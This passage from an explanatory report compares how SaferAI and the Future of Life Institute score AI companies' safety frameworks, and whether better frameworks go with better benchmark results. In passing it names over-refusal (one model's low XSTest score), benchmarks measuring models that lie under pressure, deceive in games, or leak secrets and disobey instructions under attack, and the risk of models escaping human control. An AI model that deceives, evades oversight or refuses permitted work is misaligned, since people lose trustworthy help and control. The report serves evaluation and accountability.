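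Stelling and colleagues grouped the criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. *Risk identification* covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet. *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers the limit, the warning signs and the required strength of the safeguards. *Risk treatment* covers the safeguards themselves and whether the company keeps checking them. *Risk governance* covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the result.

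Each framework received 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means that the company did not mention the subject, 50% means a decent treatment with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. A firm "we will" earned more than "we may consider". The researchers then took weighted averages:

overall score = ¼ × (identification + analysis and evaluation + treatment + governance)

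One researcher gave the first scores for three of the dimensions, another did so for governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency. This method is less rigorous than that of the White House study, in which two people scored every item separately, and it provides no rate of agreement between scorers. However, the researchers published their reasons for every score, in more than 100,000 words, so a company that disagrees can see why it lost points.

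They looked only at the frameworks, not at model cards, research papers or news reports, because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a model card may describe something the company did once. They also wanted to avoid rewarding large companies for publishing more.

### Scoring one criterion

One criterion concerns how often a company repeats its tests for dangerous capabilities. A model can become more capable after release, as people find better ways to use it or connect it to new tools, so a single round of tests can go out of date. To get full marks, a company had to commit to retesting at fixed intervals, such as every six months, and whenever the computing power behind its models had grown by a certain amount. It also had to justify the schedule.

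Anthropic included both kinds of trigger in its framework and scored 100%. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, and scored 90%. Microsoft promised to retest at least every six months and scored 75%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and the coding start-up Magic each scored 50%. Google DeepMind scored 10%, and the other six, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero.

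The weights make this criterion worth 1.25% of the overall score:

0.25 (share of capability testing) × 0.40 (share of monitoring) × 0.50 (share of risk treatment) × 0.25 (share of the total) = 0.0125

OpenAI could therefore gain 1.25 points, enough to tie Anthropic for the top score, by adding a well-argued testing schedule to its framework. It would gain these points even if it already tested that often and did not change its conduct.

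Google's 10% score has the same problem. Its May model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro said that Google tests "at a regular cadence and on exceptional capability jumps", which is roughly what the criterion asks for, but statements in model cards could not count. Likewise, Anthropic scored 100% for promising a testing schedule, and the score doesn't measure whether it kept to that schedule.

### The results

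| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
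| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| *Median* | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| *Best practice of all twelve* | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

No company reached 50% in any dimension. G42 came third, but the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write its framework. A company advised by the people who design a test will tend to do well on it, even without favouritism.

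The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately measured the companies against what they would expect of a mature, dangerous industry. They describe this standard as an aspiration rather than something companies could achieve today, so a score of 20% does not mean that a company is one-fifth as safe as it should be.

A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest such score of any dimension. No company stated the probability of severe harm that it would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not say how likely such harm would have to be before it would stop. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

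The median for risk identification was slightly lower still. Most companies watch for two to four known dangers, usually including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Nine of the twelve scored zero on searching for unknown dangers, and the other three scored 10% or less. Within risk treatment, the companies did worst on protections against models that escape human control, with a median of 6%.

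A company could reach 54%, three times the median, by copying its rivals' best practice, and the potential gain is largest in governance. At Naver and OpenAI, a board committee oversees safety decisions. G42 has a management committee for risk, and Anthropic has a senior officer responsible for its framework. Most of their rivals' frameworks include none of these, though there is no technical barrier to adding them.

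On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a smaller developer outside the five companies that Stelling and colleagues regard as the leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders may have something to learn from these developers. A company whose models are far from dangerous may also find it easy to make strict promises, because it doesn't expect to have to keep them soon.

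The ranking also depends on the criteria. Meta came out one point ahead of Google DeepMind because its framework is more explicit about how its models could lead to catastrophe and about monitoring them after release. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman that also considers a company's other safety work, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's method also does not distinguish good rules from bad ones, so a company earns points for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

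### Vague wording in a young field

The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found affects both thresholds and safeguards. Most of the companies define their thresholds with phrases like "meaningful uplift" (help that makes a real difference to an attacker) without explaining how much help is meaningful. Meta promises to reduce risk to "moderate levels". Two people could look at the same test results and reasonably disagree about whether the company had kept its word.

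Some promises have become vaguer over time. The researchers compared the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, published in September 2025, with the second, from that February. One change concerns the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is acceptably safe.

| Subject | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revising a safety case | "will be updated" using red-teaming and new analysis of threats | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
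| Threshold for speeding up AI research | Substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

If Google never revised a safety case after a model's release, it would break the February promise but not the September one. Google might act the same way under both, but only the February wording would have let outsiders catch the failure.

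There is a reasonable case for loose wording, because nobody yet knows which tests best predict real harm and a rule that seems sensible today may seem foolish in a year. A company bound to a bad threshold might have to halt a harmless model or work to pass a test that no longer matters. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this view, noting that flexibility is useful when frameworks help companies learn to manage risk but a problem when outsiders use them to hold companies to account. They think today's frameworks are better suited to learning, and don't take a position on which purpose should come first.

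The argument from youth is convincing for some of the measured criteria. Even a conscientious developer would struggle to estimate the probability that its next model causes a catastrophe, and how to control a model that resists oversight is still a research problem. The argument is much less convincing for governance. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have used internal audits and risk committees for decades, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Companies could also repeat tests on a fixed schedule without any new science.

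A company can also stay flexible without being vague, by replacing a precise rule that turns out to be a mistake with another precise rule. The Seoul text allows this as long as the company gives its reasons in public. Outsiders could then check the company's conduct against whichever version was in force. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several of the changes that Google DeepMind and xAI made in 2025. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so people can at least argue about whether its reasons were good.

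Companies that want to keep their wording loose could still let independent auditors check what they do. G42 and Anthropic promised regular outside reviews, although Anthropic's would cover whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. None of the twelve companies promised in its framework to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so all twelve scored zero on that criterion.

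## The AI Safety Index: how outside experts grade the companies

SaferAI graded only the companies' frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, uses much broader evidence. About twice a year it grades the leading AI companies on how they test their models, what they publish, how they treat whistleblowers, which laws they support and how their models behave. It hopes the grades will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Only a small part of each grade comes from measurements of how safely the models behave, though news outlets tend to report the result as a safety ranking, as Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) did.

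### From evidence to grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute started with the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It chose companies that had top models and were still investing in new ones, and included at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. That produced a list of nine. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition, as it had kept Meta six months earlier.

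The institute groups its 37 indicators into six domains. The last column of the table classifies the domains by the three kinds of measure used in this report.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, bug bounties | Process |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, incidents, military use | Outcomes |
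| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The published framework, under SaferAI's headings | Disclosure |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | Disclosure and process |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing | Disclosure and process |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published specifications, pledges signed, incident reports, stance on regulation | Disclosure |

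For each indicator, the institute's staff write a grading sheet that lists what they found about every company. One sheet covers behaviour specifications, documents that set out how a company wants its models to act. It describes Anthropic's "constitution" and OpenAI's Model Spec of about 28,000 words, and records that the other seven companies had published nothing detailed. Staff also use news reports, so a company can lose marks for conduct it would never have disclosed itself. Wang and colleagues excluded news reports when they scored the White House pledge.

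The institute sends each company a survey to fill gaps in the public evidence. The 2026 version had 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the use of new models inside the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The sheets and survey answers then go to a volunteer panel of outside experts. The 2026 panel had seven members, mostly professors, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Each reviewer grades only the domains in their own field and gives every company one letter per domain. The institute provides a grading scale with absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A. The institute doesn't tell reviewers how to weight the indicators, so one reviewer can base a Current Harms grade mostly on benchmark scores and another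 mostly on lawsuits.

Finally, the institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domains. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 3.18 for Risk Assessment, 2.43 for Current Harms, 2.65 for Safety Frameworks, 1.22 for Existential Safety, 2.82 for Governance and Accountability and 3.74 for Information Sharing:

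overall score = (3.18 + 2.43 + 2.65 + 1.22 + 2.82 + 3.74) ÷ 6 = 16.04 ÷ 6 = 2.67

Each company gets the highest letter grade whose minimum score it reaches. A B- starts at 2.7, and Anthropic scored just below that, so it got a C+.

### One domain in six

Current Harms, which makes up a sixth of the overall grade, is the only domain that the institute describes as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". If every reviewer had failed Anthropic on Current Harms in Winter 2025, its overall score would have dropped to 2.27. Anthropic would have come second, between OpenAI (2.31) and Google DeepMind (2.08).

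Measured model behaviour counts for less than a sixth of the overall grade, because only four of the nine Current Harms indicators are benchmarks. The others include whether a company watermarks its output and what rules it sets for military customers. If a reviewer weighted all nine equally, the benchmarks would make up about 7% of the overall grade (4/9 × 1/6).

The institute warns that benchmarks are only a minimum standard, because they miss harms such as chatbots encouraging suicide. Partly for this reason, it added an indicator for major incidents in 2026. The indicator covers real harm, but much of the evidence is still in dispute. For instance, reviewers marked down OpenAI and Google DeepMind over lawsuits that blame chatbots for deaths, but these claims are allegations until a court rules on them.

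### The results

The table below gives the results from July 2026. The institute published numbers for the overall scores but only letters for the domains.

| Company | Overall | Change since Winter 2025 | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
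| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
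| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | new | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three leaders' scores barely changed. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C only because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 cutoff. One reviewer could easily cause changes this small. If three people grade a domain and one raises a company from a C to a B, the company's overall score rises by 0.06, about as much as any of the leaders' scores changed.

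Anthropic's total held steady, though four of its domain grades rose and two fell. Its grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B-, even though one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The framework was still the most detailed of the nine, and reviewers apparently gave that more weight than the retreat.

Overall scores and Current Harms grades often moved in opposite directions. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while its Current Harms grade fell from D+ to D-. It gained in four other domains after it published a fuller framework and answered the survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all did better on Current Harms than in 2025 but had lower overall scores. The two new indicators make Current Harms grades hard to compare between editions, but a higher overall score does not guarantee that a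 company's models have become safer.

The index has had four editions since 2024, and the list of companies and the size of the panel changed each time.

| Edition | Companies | Reviewers | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 7 | First edition |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 6 | OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 8 | Alibaba Cloud joined; the top three kept their order |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 7 | Mistral joined; the top three kept their order; Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh |

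*Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reported the only change so far in the order of the top three companies. Existential Safety has stayed the weakest domain, with a top grade of D in both 2025 editions and D+ in 2026.

Comparisons over time are also difficult because the indicators change. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that Current Harms scores were "considerably down" in Winter 2025, largely because of recent incidents involving ChatGPT. But the institute had also just replaced two tests of how well models resist attack with different benchmarks, so some of the fall may have come from the new tests.

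### Rhetoric and conduct

The reviewers concluded in 2026 that public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match what their companies did. The Future of Life Institute goes further and calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". If that is right, companies' safety commitments largely do not translate into measured safety performance.

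The reviewers criticised both Google and OpenAI over their conduct on AI policy. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has argued that the world should take AI risk as seriously as climate change, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The reviewers found Google "largely uncooperative on policy", and the Winter 2025 report records that it opposed or lobbied against two California safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. OpenAI also opposed SB 53, and the reviewers criticised OpenAI for reversing its position on an Illinois bill within a month and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund. Elon Musk has told a jury that AI "could kill us all", but his company xAI has said little about regulation, although Musk personally supported SB 1047.

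This is good evidence that the companies' lobbying doesn't follow from their leaders' warnings, but weaker evidence about their safety practices. An executive can sincerely fear AI and still think a particular bill is badly written, and a company that lobbies against a law may still test its models carefully.

Meta is a clearer case of a company's conduct contradicting its documents. Its whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well for quality, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that forbids someone from criticising the company) and for other cases of suppressing dissent.

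The Risk Assessment sheets come closest to showing how carefully companies check their models. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute graded. Researchers use these trials to measure how much more harm people could do with the AI's help than without it. Almost no company had let outsiders independently review its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using its model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it, so any danger from that internal use went largely unexamined.

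The institute also recorded how far companies had put their frameworks into practice. Anthropic and Meta had most of their policies and safeguards in operation, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still working on theirs more than a year after the Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks. The institute took Anthropic's answer from the survey. These findings are directly relevant to whether companies do what their frameworks say, but a company's own description of its progress isn't enough to establish that it does.

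### What the reviewers can't see

The index depends mainly on public information, and the institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. The institute can't check individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. The index has no indicator for company spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it, so the public can learn little about weight security from the index, as with the White House scores.

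Companies that answer the survey score higher. The five that replied in 2026 took the top five places, and the same was true in Winter 2025. The margin can be small, though: Z.ai, the lowest-ranked company to reply in 2026, beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Between the two editions Meta started replying and xAI stopped, and their ranks roughly swapped. Part of the difference is probably because a reply gives reviewers something to credit. But companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer, and both Meta and xAI had changed in other ways. xAI, for example, faced reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of minors.

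Reviewers can also interpret the same lack of information differently. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. Both readings are defensible, but a company's grade shouldn't depend on which reviewer grades it.

Military work caused a similar problem. The institute asked reviewers to consider it for all nine companies, but they explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. They cited the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its AI and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, saw a contradiction between that report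 and Anthropic's first place. xAI has promised to supply the military "without ideological constraints", but the reviewers did not criticize it for this in their published comments.

The institute says that letting experts choose their own weights makes use of their judgement, but admits that it makes grading less consistent. Fixed weights would have problems too. In the White House scores, for example, half the companies got automatic points for watermarking. Publishing the individual grades, even without names, would be a simpler improvement. The institute keeps them confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often reviewers agreed, whereas Wang and colleagues published their rate of agreement.

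Confidentiality also makes the trend harder to interpret. Six reviewers served on both of the last two panels, two left, and Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, joined. Between those editions, DeepSeek fell from a D to an F on both governance and risk assessment. The comments on DeepSeek mostly concern missing evidence, not new misconduct. The remaining reviewers may have become stricter, or the ones who left may have been generous, but readers would need the individual grades to check.

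In the Winter 2025 edition, a grade could come from as few as three reviewers, the minimum the institute required for each domain. Each of the eight Current Harms scores in that edition could be the average of three letter grades, so just three people may have graded the only domain that measures outcomes.

### The institute's own position

The Future of Life Institute also runs Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules in the United States. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who share the institute's concerns. Russell, for instance, warned a United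 Nations conference about AI the week the index came out. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that it leaves all the grading to them. It also publishes the evidence, so a company can dispute a particular entry.

The institute's views do affect what the reviewers grade. The index includes Existential Safety as a separate domain, although the institute says leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address the subject. Removing that domain from the Winter 2025 scores raises every company's average, bringing Anthropic's to 2.96, a B-, but doesn't change the order of the eight companies. The headline that no company earned better than a C+ therefore depended on the institute's choice of domains.

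Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators are harder to defend. One gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey. This counts replies twice, since a reply already helps a company by supplying evidence for other indicators. The other gives credit for endorsing the institute's superintelligence statement, which is a position on what governments should do. The institute's rationale is that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint, but a careful developer could disagree with the statement.

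The effect on the results is probably small. With equal weights, moving from an F to an A on both indicators would raise a company's overall score by about 0.13. That could reorder Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but the gaps between the top four companies are all at least twice as large. Z.ai got only a D for Information Sharing in 2026 even though its chief executive signed the superintelligence statement, while Anthropic got a B+ even though none of its leaders signed. Removing the whole domain from the Winter 2025 scores would leave the top three in the same order and lift Meta from sixth to fourth.

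Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He took the growing number of replies as a sign that the companies care about the result. One change fits this account. Anthropic told the institute in 2025 that it would publish its whistleblowing policy, and had done so by the 2026 edition. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have published it anyway, and a published policy is the kind of improvement the index detects best.

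### Mistral and the Chinese companies

Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models. Mistral releases its model weights, so business customers can adapt the models and add the safety controls they need. It also argued that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

Open-weight companies are at a disadvantage on one indicator, which grades how well a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company that gives away its weights can't prevent that. However, this explains very little of Mistral's score. A company with open weights can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised to do in Seoul, or a whistleblowing policy. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both got a C- for Current Harms, while Mistral got an F. The institute's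 Winter 2025 report even counted the release of weights in a company's favour, as support for outside safety research, though two reviewers doubted that the benefit outweighed the danger. The institute recommends that Mistral publish a framework, take extreme risks seriously and do better on safety benchmarks. Mistral could do all of this while keeping its models open.

The Chinese companies have a better case that the index was designed for conditions outside China. AI companies in the United States show their commitment to safety largely through voluntary pledges and published policies. The Chinese government sets more of the rules, so companies there have less reason to write their own. One indicator is whether a company has reported to a scheme run by the G7, a group of countries that doesn't include China.

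The institute responded in Winter 2025 by adding a summary of Chinese law to the grading sheets, so that reviewers could judge companies in context. Reviewers then praised practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. By 2026 they were less generous, and that year's recommendations described the ratings of Chinese companies as largely a result of regulation "rather than independent safety leadership" and called the companies' deference to the government on extreme risks "complete passivity".

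This distinction makes more sense for a grade meant to reward initiative than for a measure of safety, because a user is equally protected whether a company labels its output by choice or because the law requires it. The low grades are easier to justify on the most severe risks, though, because the institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address the dangers of the most advanced models. A company that defers to the government on those dangers has no detailed standard to follow.

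Published documents can also make a company's conduct look worse than it is. In Winter 2025, Z.ai was the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results uncensored, yet it had no safety framework.

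## Do companies with better safety frameworks have safer models?

The AI Safety Index grades companies on their published safety frameworks and, separately, on Current Harms, which mainly reflects how their models behave. Comparing the two grades is the most direct test so far of whether better commitments go with safer models. Companies with better frameworks tend to get better Current Harms grades, but this is mostly because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead on both. Among the other companies, the quality of the framework has been a poor guide to how the models behave.

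### Framework scores against Current Harms scores

The Winter 2025 edition is best for this test because the Future of Life Institute published a numerical score for every domain. These scores are enough to compare the two columns, which the institute did not do itself.

| Company | Framework score | Rank | Current Harms score | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.65 | 1 | 2.43 | 1 | 0 |
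| OpenAI | 2.55 | 2 | 1.77 | 3 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.45 | 3 | 2.10 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.62 | 4 | 1.33 | 6 | 4 |
| xAI | 1.50 | 5 | 0.57 | 8 | 9 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 6 | 1.00 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.55 | 7.5 | 1.67 | 4 | 12.25 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.55 | 7.5 | 1.43 | 5 | 6.25 |

A rank correlation is a single number for how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, rank the companies on each score, letting tied companies share the average of their places. Then square the difference between each company's two ranks and add up the squares, which here come to 34.5. With *n* companies:

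rank correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

= 1 − (6 × 34.5) ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.59

This formula is slightly inaccurate when companies tie, so all the correlations below use the exact version, which also gives 0.59 here. Ranks suit these scores because a company with a 2 is not twice as safe as a company with a 1, but an ordinary correlation of the raw scores is similar, at 0.57.

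With only eight companies, a correlation of 0.59 is much weaker evidence than it would be with hundreds. Two unrelated rankings of eight companies would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in eight. The result also depends heavily on which companies are included. The correlation falls to 0.38 without Anthropic and rises to 0.71 without either DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

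The same three companies take the top three places in both rankings, which alone accounts for the positive correlation. If the order within the top three and within the bottom five were random, the correlation would still average about 0.7. The actual correlation is lower because the bottom five are close to being in reverse order, with a correlation of −0.67 among themselves. With only five companies, a correlation this far from zero would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so it is not evidence that frameworks make models less safe, though nothing in the lower group suggests that they make models safer either.

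The five companies with published safety frameworks averaged 1.64 on Current Harms, and the three without averaged 1.37. Excluding the three leaders, the average for companies with frameworks falls to 0.95. The two that remain, Meta and xAI, both scored lower than DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had no published framework.

DeepSeek's R1 still did worse than Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on two sets of tests that mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The Chinese companies' grades included credit for the watermarking that Chinese law requires, which explains some of the surprising results in the lower group.

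### The Summer 2026 grades

The Summer 2026 edition has only letter grades for the domains, so more companies tie. Across its nine companies, the correlation between framework and Current Harms grades is 0.74. A correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in forty. Part of the increase comes from Mistral, which is new to this edition and got an F on both. For the same eight companies as before, the correlation is 0.68.

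The top three companies again account for nearly all of the correlation. Among the other six, it is only 0.06. Meta had the best framework of the six, with a C-, but got a D- for Current Harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which still had no framework, each got a C- for Current Harms.

### Benchmarks that the panel did not grade

The same small panel gave both sets of grades. A reviewer who is impressed by a company's framework may grade its models more leniently, which would make the grades correlate even if framework quality and model safety were unrelated. Measuring model safety with benchmarks avoids this problem, because the panel doesn't decide the results. Those results usually have to come from outside the companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers report results on capability tests, but few report results on tests of safety, fairness and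 similar qualities.

The index includes four sets of benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, runs the most varied set, which averages six tests:

- *Agent Red Teaming*: how easily attackers can make an AI agent leak secrets or disobey its instructions.
- *Virology Capabilities Test*: whether a model refuses expert-level questions about viruses that could help someone do harm.
- *Humanity's Last Exam*: how far a model's stated confidence differs from how often it is right, over 2,500 difficult academic questions.
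- *MASK*: whether a model lies under pressure.
- *Machiavelli*: how much a model deceives others in text-based games.
- *TextQuests*: how often a model does needlessly harmful things in text adventures.

Lower scores are safer on all six, so the virology figure must be the share of dangerous questions that a model did not refuse, although the institute describes it as a refusal rate.

On the other three sets, higher scores mean safer models. Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests, covering jailbreaks, discrimination and other harms. AIR-Bench, which Stanford also runs, has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk and measures how many a model appropriately refuses. TrustLLM covers six qualities, including truthfulness, fairness and privacy. Each cell in the table shows the Winter 2025 result, then the Summer 2026 result.

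| Company | Center for AI Safety (lower is safer) | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 38.8 → 34.8 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.64 → 0.62 |
| OpenAI | 51.8 → 42.3 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| Google DeepMind | 67.8 → 57.7 | 0.91 → 0.87 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.57 |
| Meta | 65.1 → none | 0.91 → none | 0.71 → none | 0.60 → none |
| xAI | 55.0 → 47.1 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.40 → 0.77 | 0.62 → 0.57 |
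| Z.ai | 65.3 → 54.5 | none → 0.81 | 0.55 → 0.94 | 0.62 → 0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 62.9 → 60.2 | 0.87 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.78 | 0.62 → 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 71.3 → 56.3 | none → 0.98 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| Mistral | none → 69.3 | none → 0.67 | none → 0.40 | none → 0.50 |

The next table shows how closely companies' ranking on each measure matches their ranking on safety frameworks. A positive number means companies with better frameworks tended to do better on that measure.

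| Outcome measure | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current Harms grade | 0.59 (8 companies) | 0.74 (9 companies) |
| Center for AI Safety | 0.60 (8) | 0.84 (8) |
| HELM Safety | 0.87 (6) | 0.67 (8) |
| AIR-Bench | 0.60 (8) | 0.32 (8) |
| TrustLLM | 0.18 (8) | 0.58 (8) |

All ten correlations are positive, so favouritism by the panel can't be the whole explanation. They aren't independent, though, because they cover nearly the same companies and the benchmarks are also part of the Current Harms grade. Anthropic and OpenAI are near the top of almost every list, which raises the correlations.

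Google DeepMind fits the pattern less well. It had the third-best framework in both editions, but in Winter 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-worst average on the Center for AI Safety's tests. xAI, with a much weaker framework, had the third-best average.

SaferAI's framework scores also allow a comparison that doesn't rely on the panel for either measure. Stelling and colleagues scored five of the companies in the Winter 2025 index, and those scores have a correlation of 0.70 with the Center for AI Safety's results. That agrees with the other figures, but with only five companies, only an almost perfect correlation would rule out chance.

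Some of the Summer 2026 results should be read with caution because data is missing. The highest correlation, 0.84, depends on Alibaba Cloud having no result for Agent Red Teaming. Most companies score badly on that test, so Alibaba Cloud's average looks better than it should. Leaving the test out for every company lowers the correlation to 0.70. The benchmark tables also have no results for Meta's newest model, and Meta was one of the companies that fitted the pattern worst.

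Two of Google DeepMind's results are also odd. Its model has an accuracy of zero on the HELM Safety test for discrimination. Random guessing would do better, and the previous model scored 0.96, so the test probably failed to run properly. The published average of 0.87 leaves out the zero. Including it would lower the HELM Safety correlation from 0.67 to 0.48. On AIR-Bench, the company's published average of 0.77 is lower than all four of its component scores, which range from 0.81 to 0.85. Using a simple average of those four instead would raise the AIR-Bench correlation from 0.32 to 0.44. With so few companies, one faulty score can noticeably change the correlation.

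### Companies compared with themselves

A company that takes safety seriously may write a better framework and also build safer models, without one causing the other. Research on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme dealt with a similar problem by comparing each firm with itself over time. The same comparison is possible here on a small scale. If frameworks make models safer, the companies whose frameworks improved between the two editions should have improved most on the benchmarks.

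On AIR-Bench, xAI's and Anthropic's scores moved in the opposite direction from their framework grades. xAI's score rose from 0.40 to 0.77 while its grade fell from D+ to D, and Anthropic's score fell from 0.90 to 0.86 while its grade rose from C+ to B-. DeepSeek and Z.ai had not published frameworks, yet DeepSeek's score rose from 0.48 to 0.78 and Z.ai's from 0.55 to 0.94, the highest of any company.

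This comparison is rough. Anthropic and OpenAI had little room to improve because they already scored 0.90 or above. Z.ai's earlier result was for GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller model than the flagship the index otherwise used. Seven months is also a short time for a framework to affect how a company trains its models. Still, the results show that a company can make its models refuse many more harmful requests without writing a framework or improving the one it has.

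A high refusal rate isn't always a sign of good judgment, either. Z.ai's newer model scored 0.46 on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model balances harmlessness with helpfulness. No other company scored below 0.75. A model that refuses too readily could score highest on AIR-Bench but poorly on XSTest. Excessive refusal may not fully explain the low score, though, because Z.ai's model also scored lowest on a separate test of simple safety prompts.

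### What frameworks cover and what benchmarks test

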